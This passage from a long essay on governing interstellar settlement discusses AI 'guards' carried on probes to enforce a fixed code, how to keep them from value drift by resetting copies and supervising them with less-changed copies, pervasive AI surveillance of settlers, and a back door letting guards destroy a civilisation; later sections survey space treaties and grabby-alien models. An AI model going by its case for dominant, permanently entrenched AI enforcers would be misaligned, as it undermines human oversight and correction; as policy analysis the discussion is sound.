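A guard also has to learn about the place it guards, and learning might change what it wants. People's values seem to be scattered through their habits of thought rather than kept as a separate list of goals, and the same may be true of AI. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, telling it only what it needs to know, and asking for a ruling. MacAskill accepts their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

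The institution could also start several fresh copies and give them the evidence in different orders. If they disagreed, something other than the original rule would be deciding the case. Copies that do practical work could be reset often to a tested state and supervised by copies that have learned less and so had less chance to change. If some argument kept confusing the copies, the institution could refuse to hear it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that no new questions arose.

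Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage, and that an institution could defend itself once it dominates its territory. They are less sure about drift, because they can't rule out causes that nobody has thought of. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

If every expedition set out with the same stable values, distant settlements could keep those values without ever communicating with each other. The expeditions could also carry an agreed procedure for resolving any differences that had arisen by the time their settlements met.

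### What a guard would need

Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably want what its designers intended, a problem researchers call alignment. Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution could get by with solving an easier version. Its AI systems would not have to be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution can prevent anyone from running better ones.

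A guard that controlled the machines on a probe would be dominant when the probe landed. To stay dominant, it would have to stop the settlers from building an AI that could outwit it. That would be a very large restriction for a minimal singleton to impose, since AI would probably do most of the settlers' work. Forethought's superintelligent guard would need this restriction less, but its designers would have to solve the harder version of the alignment problem.

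Settlers who resented the guard would have thousands of years to look for a weakness. Finnveden and colleagues consider giving every person an AI to watch them, and estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about ten dollars an hour. Constant surveillance would then cost about 88,000 dollars a year for each settler, or about 400 dollars after thirty years if the price of computing fell sixfold every decade, the slowest historical rate they cite. They doubt that this much surveillance would be necessary. A dominant institution may only have to prevent extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel, which is roughly what Forethought's guards would look for.

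The authority would also need a way to correct rules that turned out to be mistaken. MacAskill imagines probes whose machines build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. Suppose that home discovers a mistake D years after launching a probe at a fraction v of light speed towards a star L light-years away. The probe lands L/v years after launch and the correction arrives after D + L years, so the settlement lives under the mistaken rule for

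D − L × (1/v − 1) years,

or not at all if this is negative. The answer is never more than D. If home took 50 years to notice the mistake and the probe flew at 0.9c, a settlement 100 light-years away would live with it for 39 years, and any settlement more than 450 light-years away would receive the correction before the probe landed.

But whoever controlled the transmitter could rewrite the law everywhere, and a bad correction would spread at the speed of light. Guards could protect themselves by waiting a century before acting on any new instruction. A recall sent from home within that century would reach every settlement in time, because it would travel as fast as the instruction. Good corrections would also take effect a century late, which could matter a great deal to people suffering under a bad rule.

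Rules on board would not remove the need to control departures, because somebody would still have to make sure that every probe carried them. Inspectors would check the software of departing craft and stop only those that failed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that unauthorised departures would probably stop being dangerous once the institution's own wave of settlement controlled everything within reach, so the inspections might eventually end.

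The authority need not be a world government. MacAskill describes a treaty under which two countries build their military and police AI systems to uphold the same terms and inspect each other's systems to confirm it. Rival powers could design a guard together in the same way, but they would need to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can do reliably yet.

### Stone's six requirements

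Stone's 2025 essay lists six things that a government would need in order to prevent galaxy-scale hazards and astronomical suffering. The right-hand columns below compare these requirements with guards carried on probes.

| Requirement | What guards could offer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It spreads ahead of the settlers, or with them | A guard on every probe | Ships that left before the rule existed |
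| Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it | Many copies, in control from the first landing | Settlers with thousands of years to try |
| It knows every route to disaster | An AI that does its own research | Physics that nobody has discovered |
| It can observe any activity on those routes | Monitors in laboratories, factories and computers | Cruelty hidden inside a computer |
| It has the power to stop anyone | Control of local industry | Abuse of that power |
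| It can detect emerging alien civilisations and work with them or absorb them | A lookout at every star | Aliens who are stronger |

Stone says that a government that knew every danger, saw every attempt and could stop it would resemble God. He thinks people would have to build something like that, or at least a superintelligence, before they settled other stars. He concedes that the idea has "very authoritarian vibes" and hopes a long period of reflection would reveal a freer alternative.

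A guard's need to know every route to disaster conflicts with its need to stay unchanged. The surest way to stop it from drifting is to limit what it learns, but a guard that stopped learning would miss any hazard that nobody had discovered by then. A guard that kept up with the settlers' physics would have to keep revising its beliefs about the world, and so would risk drifting in the way that Finnveden and colleagues are least sure how to prevent. The conflict could be reduced by leaving research to copies that have no power and letting a fresh copy of the original AI decide what to do about their findings. The fresh copy would still have to understand the findings, which might take a lot of learning.

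Ships that left early are a smaller problem if faster ones can overtake them. Stone expects the first settlers to be in no hurry to move on, so a later mission could invite them to join the system. He dislikes this idea because the settlers might not feel free to refuse. They might also be able to fight off the mission.

If the government failed and astronomical suffering took hold, he thinks destroying the civilisation might be the lesser evil, so the designers might include a back door that permits it. This option looks dangerous because every guard would then contain instructions for letting a galaxy's civilisation be destroyed. A settler could trigger them by faking the right evidence, or a guard could follow them after misjudging what it saw.

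### Making settlers weaker, more alike or fewer

Stone has since asked what makes disaster nearly inevitable. He blames the presence of very many actors who are powerful enough to cause it and different enough to decide independently. Removing any one of these three conditions would reduce the danger. He wants a remedy that still lets civilisation use most of the resources within reach, keeps lives worth living, and leaves people free to choose their own goals.

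An authority could cap what each settlement may own below the level needed to start a disaster, and let one enforcer exceed the cap. This would work if the hazards needed enormous amounts of energy, as Stone supposes vacuum decay might. But if Strumia is right that the hard part is precision, a cap on energy would help only if the equipment were also gigantic. Two settlements below the cap might also pool their resources, so Stone expects the enforcer to oversee communications between them, which would limit their freedom.

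Strong defence means that enforcing the cap from outside would take a lot of resources. If each settlement may own one star, then at Stone's estimate of 5 to 1 the enforcer needs more than five stars within reach of each settlement. To strike within a decade or so of seeing an offence, it would need those stars to be within about ten light-years. In a neighbourhood like ours, that is about half of the stars in range, assuming they are all equally useful. At Stone's upper estimate of 20 to 1, there would not be enough stars. An enforcer inside the settlement from the beginning avoids this problem, which is the best argument for sending guards with the settlers.

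Neighbours could enforce the cap together, since none would want another to dominate. At 5 to 1, they would need a coalition of at least six settlements that each spent nearly everything it had, but each would gain by leaving the fighting to the others. Stone expects the arrangement to fail often, because a few settlements that thought the cap was foolish could combine to break it, and among billions of settlements some surely would.

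Built-in monitoring would require less force. In a version that Stone quotes, a network of machines would check whether anyone was building a device that could destroy the vacuum, immediately delete irrelevant data, and raise an alarm if it found something. The monitors would have no weapons. This would protect privacy much better than a police force that kept records, if the settlers could verify the deletion. But an alarm is useful only if someone is close enough to act on it before the device is used. Monitors would have to notice the preparations years in advance or act as guards, with the power to shut down the equipment themselves.

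The same AI could also run every star system, so they would all do much the same thing, and updates from a central place could keep them in step. Stone notes that the centre would be a single point of failure. This uniformity would also remove most of the variety that makes settling many worlds attractive, unless the AI left people free to differ in everything that doesn't threaten their neighbours.

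The last approach is to use the stars without founding independent societies around them. Machines could bring resources home, as the Arb Research post suggested, or use them on the spot, for example to run computers that generate happiness. Moving matter home quickly would waste much of it, since accelerating hydrogen to a tenth of light speed takes about 70 per cent of the energy that fusing it would release. At a hundredth of light speed it takes less than 1 per cent, but a cargo from 100 light-years away would take 10,000 years to arrive.

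Harvesters would also have to stay obedient for that long without drifting, but they would not face inhabitants trying to change their instructions, as guards would.

A compromise is to let people live around other stars in virtual worlds, run by machines that they cannot influence. Nobody inside could launch a probe or tamper with the vacuum. A commenter on Stone's 2025 essay proposes great freedom in such worlds and strict rules only for people who choose to act in the physical universe. Incorruptible AI guardians would escort those people to new stars and check what they built. The plan requires that digital minds can be conscious, which Stone believes and some philosophers deny. The machines would also have to monitor the virtual worlds to prevent cruelty there, so the commenter adds a limit on how much anyone can suffer.

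### Would this still be one singleton?

A million guards around a million stars, each acting alone for centuries, could still form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though they would look very little like a single government. He says a singleton could arise when a moral code spreads everywhere and enforces itself, for instance by requiring people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people have joined and can detect cheats, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. He adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole society.

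Settlements around different stars would have a weaker selfish reason to obey a shared code. A merchant shunned by a whole city will soon be poor, but a settlement with its own star can live without its neighbours' goodwill, though it might miss out on their inventions. A code enforced only by shunning would therefore be hard to uphold. A code enforced by an armed guard in every settlement would be self-enforcing only in a different sense, because it would rely on force rather than self-interest.

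It is also debatable whether a narrow code is prescriptive enough. Forethought's guards would stop every threat to their own supremacy but leave most other matters, such as taxation and territory, to the settlers. The guards could perhaps intervene in those matters, as a government that chooses not to levy a tax still has the power to levy it.

A more practical test is whether two guards that disagree would follow the same procedure and accept its result. If so, they act as one agency, though a slow one. If each enforces its own interpretation of the rules, the settlements have two authorities with a common origin. Guards too far apart ever to affect each other would be separate singletons under Bostrom's definition, even if their code were identical.

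The requirement that a singleton control settlement is easier to meet if settlers carry its code with them, because it would not have to send orders across light-years. But the singleton would have to be complete before the first settlers left, since a settlement that had already grown powerful might reject any controls that arrived later. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution on Earth could instead become stable gradually, first for a few decades and then for centuries, while its founders made up their minds.

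### One mistake, copied everywhere

Comparing copies removes random errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. If the original guard misunderstood its code, every copy would misunderstand it in the same way. Each probe could instead carry three guards of different designs, with at least two required to agree. If each design had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that two or more were flawed would be about 0.03 per cent. Designs made by similar engineers from similar data would probably share some flaws, so the real gain would be smaller.

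The shared mistake could also be political. Bostrom describes how the damage is limited when an ordinary state goes wrong, since rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to better societies elsewhere. A bad singleton faces none of these checks, so "all the eggs are in one basket". On Earth, its victims could still hope that the regime would someday collapse. A regime enforced by guards that restored themselves from perfect copies might never collapse, and emigrants would find the same guards wherever they went.

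MacAskill thinks that people who manage to seize control of the world are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. He adds that a regime able to design its citizens could make people who approved of it, so it would not need to oppress them. He also warns that a world that began by agreeing on a few minimal moral rules could gradually lock in much more. A narrow code would protect against tyranny only if the guards enforced the limits on its scope as strictly as its prohibitions.

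The founders could allow for change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all but a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Voting works poorly when the voters live thousands of light-years apart, so each region might need the power to amend its own code, except for a shared core that protects the other regions. Choosing what belongs in that core would be the founders' most important decision and the one they would be most likely to get wrong. Refusing to decide would not keep the future open, because Finnveden and colleagues also count it as lock-in if many independent groups set out in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible.

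Control might be unnecessary if advanced civilisations all came to agree that they should not destroy everyone, a convergence that Stone finds reassuring. Bostrom would call that agreement a singleton too, even though nobody had to build it, because he counts shared values as a kind of agency.

A few exceptions among a billion settlements could be enough to defeat this hope. Finnveden and colleagues say that institutions that keep reflecting might well converge, but an institution can protect its founding values by refusing to reflect. A settlement founded to preserve a creed would have a strong reason to refuse.

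## Does space law offer a model for governing expansion?

An authority over departures could build on the space law that states have been making since the 1960s. A United Nations collection (2002) contains the five main treaties. To govern expansion, rules would have to bind everyone who can launch, let others check for violations, include some means of enforcement, and apply at other stars as well as in the solar system.

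### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October, almost two years before the first Moon landing. It now binds nearly every country that can launch into space, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Japan. Iran, which has put satellites into orbit on its own rockets, signed the treaty but never ratified it. The Secure World Foundation (2025) counted 116 parties at the start of 2024, and the *Outer Space Treaty* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists 118 as of March 2026, which leaves about 75 members of the United Nations outside it.

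Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by "any other means". Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space. Together these rules resemble the open frontier in Hanson's model, where each oasis goes to whoever lands first. They may also rule out the simplest remedy for a wasteful race, an agreement on who gets which stars, because states that divided the galaxy among themselves would presumably be appropriating it. States could amend the treaty. They could also give the stars to a body that represented all of humanity and granted licences, because Article II applies only to "national" appropriation. Some have suggested that the same word leaves private companies free to claim land. Most lawyers reply that a state cannot give its companies a title it may not hold itself.

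Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies. States may still send weapons through space, as LegaCarta, a treaty database, points out, and ballistic missiles travel this way. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, so the term would not obviously cover giant lasers orbiting the Sun, self-replicating probes or asteroids steered towards a planet.

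Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is probably the most useful provision for controlling departures. It makes each state responsible for everything its companies and citizens do in space, and requires the "appropriate" state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. Nobody in a member state can therefore lawfully launch a private probe without a government's permission. But governments only have to refuse activities that would break the treaty, and the treaty does not prohibit founding a settlement.

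Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel in space and on other worlds, much as a ship on the high seas stays under the law of its flag state. On paper, settlers around another star would still be subject to that state's courts. The treaty has no rules for children born there, or for a settlement that declares itself a state. A newly independent settlement would not have signed it, so governments on Earth would have to argue that the ban on appropriation had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign.

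Other states can check compliance in two main ways. Under Article XII, they may visit stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies if they give reasonable notice and open their own in return. This right doesn't cover a craft in flight or a factory in open space. Under Article IX, a state must consult others before doing anything it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with their activities. Other states may also ask for talks about a project that worries them, but they cannot veto it.

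The Outer Space Treaty has no court or inspectors. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a state pay for any damage its space objects do on Earth, and for damage in space if the state was at fault. If the two sides cannot settle, a commission decides, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million. Compensation after the damage is a reasonable way to deal with a crashed satellite, but it is useless against a galaxy-scale hazard, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

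States have mostly kept to the treaty anyway. In almost 60 years no government has claimed a celestial body, and none is known to have put a nuclear weapon into orbit. This record is hard to interpret because few states could have done these things, and those that could had little reason to. The treaty may not hold once states have more reason to break it. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit.

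Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty under Article XVI by giving a year's written notice, without giving a reason. A government planning a launch that the treaty prohibits could give notice while it was still building the probe.

The treaty's best lesson may be that states can agree quickly. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for space in December 1963, and a binding treaty was in force less than four years later, compared with 21 years for the Law of the Sea. States were mostly giving up things they could not yet do. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that governments might agree more easily on the very distant future than on satellites or mining, because they care little about gains that may arrive after they have disappeared. They might then vote for whatever made them look cooperative. 80,000 Hours admits it isn't obvious that this happens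 in practice, and the next major space treaty gives some reason to doubt it.

### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement opened for signature in December 1979, when lunar mining was at least several decades away. It declares the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" and bars any state, company or person from owning the ground or the resources in it. The parties promised to set up an international regime for mining when it was "about to become feasible". The regime would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had helped to explore the Moon. The agreement set no date and created no organisation to run the regime, and the parties have never created one.

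The Moon Agreement's inspection rules are stronger than those of the Outer Space Treaty. Every party must open its vehicles and stations on the Moon to all the others, whereas the Outer Space Treaty requires this only on a basis of reciprocity. States must also report on a mission to the UN Secretary-General after launch, and every 30 days if it lasts more than 60 days. But the agreement applies only out to the edge of the solar system, where governing from Earth starts to become difficult.

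The agreement also has very few parties. It came into force in 1984 and had 17 at the start of 2025. The United States, Russia and China never signed it, while India and France signed but did not ratify. Kazakhstan is a party, which matters a little because it leases the Baikonur launch site to Russia. In the United States, the groups that lobbied against the agreement included the L5 Society, whose members wanted to build settlements in space and feared that a profit-sharing regime would deter investment.

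Saudi Arabia is the only state to have left the Moon Agreement. It gave notice in January 2023, about six months after joining the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles that permits mining, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. It faced no penalty. This is a bad sign for any plan to settle the principle early and the details later, because a party can leave just as the details begin to matter.

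The Law of the Sea also declares the deep seabed a common heritage. Unlike the Moon, the seabed has an organisation to manage it, the International Seabed Authority, which issues exploration contracts. The United States never joined the Authority, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law. So a common heritage regime can exist for decades without binding a powerful state that refuses to join.

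### Mining laws and the Artemis Accords

Several states have passed their own laws on space mining to fill a gap in international law. The United States was first, in 2015, with a law that lets its citizens own and sell whatever they extract from an asteroid or the Moon but disclaims sovereignty over those bodies. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. Critics, including Russia, argue that a government that grants rights to resources nobody owns is in effect appropriating them.

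These laws have rarely been tested in practice. Japan licensed the company ispace to collect lunar dust and sell it to NASA, but ispace's lander crashed in April 2023.

The Artemis Accords support the same view of mining. Their signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. The first eight states signed on 13 October 2020, according to *Portugal became the 60th member of the Artemis Agreement* (2026). A NASA notice reposted in El Dispensador's *Principles for a Safe, Peaceful, and Prosperous Future in Space* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 63 in April 2026. They also agree to use safety zones, which are areas around a site where visitors should notify the operator and coordinate with it to avoid damage. A zone should be no larger than the activity needs, end when the activity ends, and respect the right of free access. Critics worry that a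 zone around the only ice in a crater would in practice keep others out.

The Artemis Accords are explicitly political commitments rather than a treaty. A signatory that ignored them would not be breaking the law unless it also broke the Outer Space Treaty. The Accords cover civil activities on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, and in the space between them, but have no provisions about other stars.

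The Artemis Accords have gained more than three times as many members in under six years as the Moon Agreement has in over 40. Signing them requires few concessions and may win a country a part in NASA's lunar programme. A future authority over departures could offer similar benefits, such as cheap launches or a share in the energy from a Dyson swarm, to states that accepted its rules. These would work less well as incentives for states that could provide them for themselves.

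China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they agreed to build an International Lunar Research Station together, and 80,000 Hours describes their programme as having its own governance framework, in effect a rival to the Accords. A few countries, including Thailand, have joined both. If the United States and China wanted the same patch of lunar ice for their bases, neither framework would settle the dispute, because each binds only its own members, and the Accords are only a political commitment. The two countries would have to consult each other under the Outer Space Treaty.

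### Slow work at the United Nations

The United Nations is trying to agree on principles for everyone through a working group on space resources, which is part of its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) gives the group's mandate and timetable in *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The group is due to finish in 2027, when the General Assembly might adopt its principles as a resolution.

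*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) shows the state of the text in July 2025. Freeland and Ahmed, the group's chair and vice-chair, put the many disputed passages in brackets. One bracketed clause states that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. Other parts repeat the ban on appropriation and require governments to authorise and continuously supervise mining companies. One member proposed that states consider setting up a special international body to ensure compliance with the law on space resources. This is the closest that current negotiations come to an authority over expansion, but the proposal only asks states to consider such a body and does not specify its powers.

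A bracketed definition would exclude solar energy from "space resources". If that wording is adopted, the principles would apply to a company that mined an asteroid to build a Dyson swarm, but not to its use of the Sun's energy.

Members also disagree about whether mining is allowed at all. A later draft, from October 2025, included a possible clause, similar to one in the Accords, saying that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists this clause among four proposed principles on which there was not yet a common understanding. Another draft followed in December 2025. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, an automatic transcript from April 2026, records the chair's plan for the next steps. The chair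 planned to circulate a consolidated version by early September, hold further talks from 24 September and reach consensus by 2027.

Consensus will be hard to reach. COPUOS has 110 member states, and any one of them can block a decision. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes how the committee failed to adopt the report of its June 2026 meeting. One dispute was over the phrase "developing countries", which the United States had rejected. The United Nations is also short of money, and its space office is struggling to update the register of launched objects, which is the closest thing the world has to an official list of departures from Earth.

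In another United Nations transcript, from April 2026, an apparently American delegate tells the Legal Subcommittee that existing law is effective and that states need no further binding agreements. The same committee produced the Outer Space Treaty in the 1960s, but it had only 28 members then and mainly needed Washington and Moscow to agree. An agreement on departures would probably also have to begin with the few governments able to launch probes.

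### How far each set of rules reaches

| Rules | Do they bind everyone who can launch? | Can others check? | How are they enforced? | Do they cover other stars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Nearly everyone, until a state leaves | Visits to sites on celestial bodies | Diplomacy and compensation claims | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Moon Agreement | No, only 17 states | Visits to any party's craft and stations | Diplomacy | No |
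| Artemis Accords | No, they are voluntary | Information that signatories choose to share | Loss of goodwill, or perhaps of a place in NASA's plans | No |
| National mining laws | Only companies under each state's jurisdiction | The licensing government can | Courts, fines and lost licences | Possibly |
| United Nations draft | No, if the non-binding clause survives | Information that states share | No means agreed | Probably |
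| Chinese-Russian lunar programme | No, only its partners | Depends on the partners | Depends on the partners | No |

The Outer Space Treaty has by far the widest reach, because it applies to all of outer space and its celestial bodies. National laws are the only rules in the table backed by police and courts. Article VI of the treaty connects the two by obliging each government to use its own law to control its own companies. The government that licenses a private launch today therefore has authority over its departure. This arrangement could be effective while a few countries control nearly all the rockets, but it depends on every one of those governments wanting to refuse permission, and it doesn't restrain the governments themselves.

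### A factory that moves on

Suppose a company in Luxembourg wants to send a factory to an asteroid, have it copy itself using local rock, and later send one of the copies to another star. The company buys a launch from Florida.

Before launch, the company needs permission from Luxembourg, its home state, under both Article VI and Luxembourg's mining law. American officials will also review the payload for safety, national security, foreign policy and treaty obligations. Neither government has a specific rule about self-copying machines, but either could refuse. If both agree, they decide which of them will register the factory, and that state informs the United Nations as soon as practicable. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires the date and place of launch, the basic shape of the orbit and the object's "general function". That function could truthfully be given as "asteroid mining",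 and the Convention's list does not require the company to disclose where the factory's descendants are going.

Once it arrives, the factory may land wherever it does not interfere with others. The company can't own the asteroid, but under Luxembourg's law it can own whatever the factory extracts. This distinction is hard to maintain when the machine copies itself. If a 30-gram seed doubled its mass every month, it would use up an asteroid a kilometre across in under four years. The company would leave nothing for anyone else to use, without ever having claimed the asteroid. The July 2025 draft principles would require states to restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable, but this would have little effect on an asteroid that had been used up.

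Article VIII protects the ownership of objects constructed on a celestial body, so the copies presumably belong to the company. It is less clear whether any state must register them. Under the Registration Convention, that duty falls on a state that launches an object or pays for the launch, or whose territory or facility the object leaves from. A copy that takes off from an asteroid leaves from no state's territory, and Luxembourg might argue that it did not launch the copy. Opponents could reply that the original factory is a Luxembourg facility.

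Luxembourg would still have to authorise the onward flight, because Article VI covers national activities anywhere in space. The company might try to avoid this requirement by moving its headquarters to a country outside the treaty. Luxembourg or the United States, whichever had registered the original factory, would keep jurisdiction over it, but the treaty does not define which government is the "appropriate" one for a company that has moved.

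No existing rule bans the interstellar launch. Luxembourg would have to consult other states beforehand only if it had reason to think the probe would interfere with their activities in space, and nobody has any activities around other stars. Other states could ask for talks if they feared the probe, but the company could launch while the talks went on. Article IX also requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, which might matter if the destination had life.

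The best legal objection to the launch rests on Article VI's duty of continuing supervision. Luxembourg could hardly supervise a settlement around even the nearest star, because a signal would take more than eight years to get there and back. A government that wanted to stop the launch could argue that Article VI already prohibits private settlement of other stars, since no state may authorise what it cannot supervise. The company's lawyers would reply that the duty requires only whatever supervision is practicable. They could add that no state objected to the Voyager probes, which NASA will lose contact with when their power runs out. But the Voyagers are a weak precedent because they are government craft and cannot copy themselves.

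The wording favours the stricter reading, since supervision that stops when a probe gets too far away is hardly "continuing". But no court has automatic jurisdiction to impose this reading, and a government that liked the project would choose the looser one. If the probe carried a guard of the kind Forethought proposes, Luxembourg could even claim to be supervising the settlement through the guard. The government could also avoid the argument by launching the probe itself, because the duty to authorise and supervise applies only to non-governmental bodies.

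If the probe's descendants later damaged somebody else's settlement, compensation would be hard to get. Luxembourg would be liable only if it had been at fault and the descendants counted as its space objects. Only states and some international organisations can bring a claim, so an independent settlement would first need other governments to recognise it as a state.

If other governments did manage to use the treaty against the project, Luxembourg could give a year's notice and withdraw while the factory was still working on the asteroid.

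## What if other civilisations are already expanding?

Treaties, launch licences and guards on probes can control only people and machines that come from Earth. Ćirković objects that the case against settling space ignores extraterrestrial life. If other civilisations are spreading, humanity would leave the stars to them by staying home, and a disaster able to cross galaxies could begin beyond human control. How much this matters depends mostly on when the nearest civilisation would reach us.

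### Grabby civilisations

The best-known estimate is by Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, never die out, and visibly change the space they take. The model has three parameters, each of which they fit to a fact about our own situation.

The chance that a civilisation appears on a planet within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ, where n is the number of very unlikely steps life must pass through, each of which would usually take far longer than the planet lasts. Cancer researchers use the same formula because a cell needs several rare mutations to become malignant. If all the steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, with gaps of about T/(n + 1). Earth has 1.1 billion years left of a habitable period of about 5.4 billion, which suggests about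 four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve. Hanson and colleagues settle on six, with anything from three to twelve plausible.

Another is how often grabby civilisations start, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from the date at which humanity appeared. If a civilisation takes six unlikely steps to evolve, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing one. Most stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most civilisations ought to appear in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for a trillion years, humanity is in the earliest 1 per cent. Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that evolves in empty space must do so early. They then treat our date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation. This works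 even if humanity never expands, just as you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you are able to jump, even if you never jump.

The remaining number is the speed at which grabby civilisations expand, and the fact that we see none suggests it is more than half of light speed. On these figures, they already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If they expanded at less than a third of light speed, we would almost certainly see their regions as discs in the sky, most of them much larger than the full Moon. If they travel almost as fast as light, their ships arrive soon after they first become visible, so few people ever see them coming.

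The result is roughly one grabby civilisation per million galaxies. Each eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants also expanded, they would meet such a civilisation after 200 million to 2 billion years.

Civilisations that stay quiet could be more common. But Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect the Milky Way to have had even one other civilisation only if fewer than one in ten thousand ever becomes grabby. So if there are quiet civilisations in our galaxy, nearly every civilisation probably dies out or stays at home. Lasting bans on expansion would be one explanation.

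### Why a crowded universe could look empty

Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, gives a formula for the chance of seeing an expanding civilisation. If expanders hold a fraction h of the universe and move at a fraction v of light speed, the chance that at least one is visible from an untouched galaxy is

1 − (1 − h)ᵏ, where k = 1/v³ − 1.

The exponent k depends on how much larger the region whose light has reached us is than the region whose ships would have reached us. If expanders hold half the universe and move at 50 per cent of light speed, the probability that we would see at least one is 99 per cent. At 90 per cent of light speed, it is 23 per cent.

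Olson is more cautious than Hanson about how many expanding civilisations there are. He says the rate at which they appear is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, and he uses the date of our own appearance only to set an upper limit on that rate. At the limit, expanding civilisations hold 63 per cent of galaxies, and we are among the last 7 to 10 per cent of civilisations to appear in an untouched galaxy. Lower rates also fit the evidence. The analysis in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) is consistent with either expanders that we can't see or none at all.

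Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, drops the hard steps, noting that Mills and colleagues challenged them in 2025. He keeps only the speed of an expansion wave, the rate at which galaxies launch waves, and the earliest time a wave can start. A wave can be anything that spreads and leaves no observers like us behind it. If waves could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at a tenth of light speed, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. At close to light speed, one per billion would be enough. So either launches are extraordinarily rare, or we live in a region that no wave has reached yet.

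### Or are we alone?

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argue that an empty sky should not surprise us. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars and the lack of any sign of aliens. People usually arrive at it by multiplying best guesses. Suppose a star needs nine things to go right before it hosts a civilisation, and the best guess for each is one chance in ten. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations. But if each chance could be anything from zero to one in five, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few very small chances are enough to make it so. The real uncertainties are far wider, especially about how easily life begins. Taking into account that we see no aliens, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at between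 39 and 85 per cent.

One grabby civilisation per million galaxies would mean roughly a million of them in the same volume. The disagreement arises mainly because Sandberg and his co-authors don't use humanity's early date as evidence. What that date shows depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which astronomical observations can't settle.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random pick from some group of observers who actually exist. Hanson and colleagues in effect treat humanity as a random pick from all advanced civilisations, which makes it unlikely that humanity would be very early unless some deadline cuts off later ones. If the group includes only civilisations on planets that last about as long as Earth, humanity isn't especially early, and a deadline is hardly needed to explain its timing. Humanity also looks less early if the planets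 of small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues are arguably inconsistent, because they estimate the number of hard steps from what is typical for a planet like Earth but measure earliness against civilisations everywhere.

Under the self-indication assumption, you favour a theory in proportion to how many observers in your situation it implies. A theory that implies a thousand civilisations looking out at an empty sky starts with a thousandfold advantage over a theory that implies one. The assumption therefore strongly favours the existence of other civilisations, since a universe that produces civilisations easily has more observers like us, up to the point where expanding civilisations crowd them out. Kipping finds that the assumption most favours theories in which expanders have filled about 63 per cent of the universe.

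Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right, so a reasonable person could think that expanding neighbours are unlikely or that they are nearly certain. An authority on Earth would have to plan for both possibilities.

### How long could Earth afford to wait?

In the grabby model, if humanity stayed at home, its nearest neighbour would reach Earth in about twice the time the two civilisations would take to meet if both expanded at the same speed. That is roughly 400 million years at the early end of the estimate and 4 billion at the late end.

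Suppose that humanity waits P years before leaving and that the neighbour would arrive after A years. The border then forms closer to home by a share P/A of its distance. If neighbours are equally close on every side, the share of humanity's region lost is

1 − (1 − P/A)³.

Speed does not affect the result, provided both sides travel equally fast. The last column gives the loss if there are no neighbours, based on Ord's figures for the expansion of the universe.

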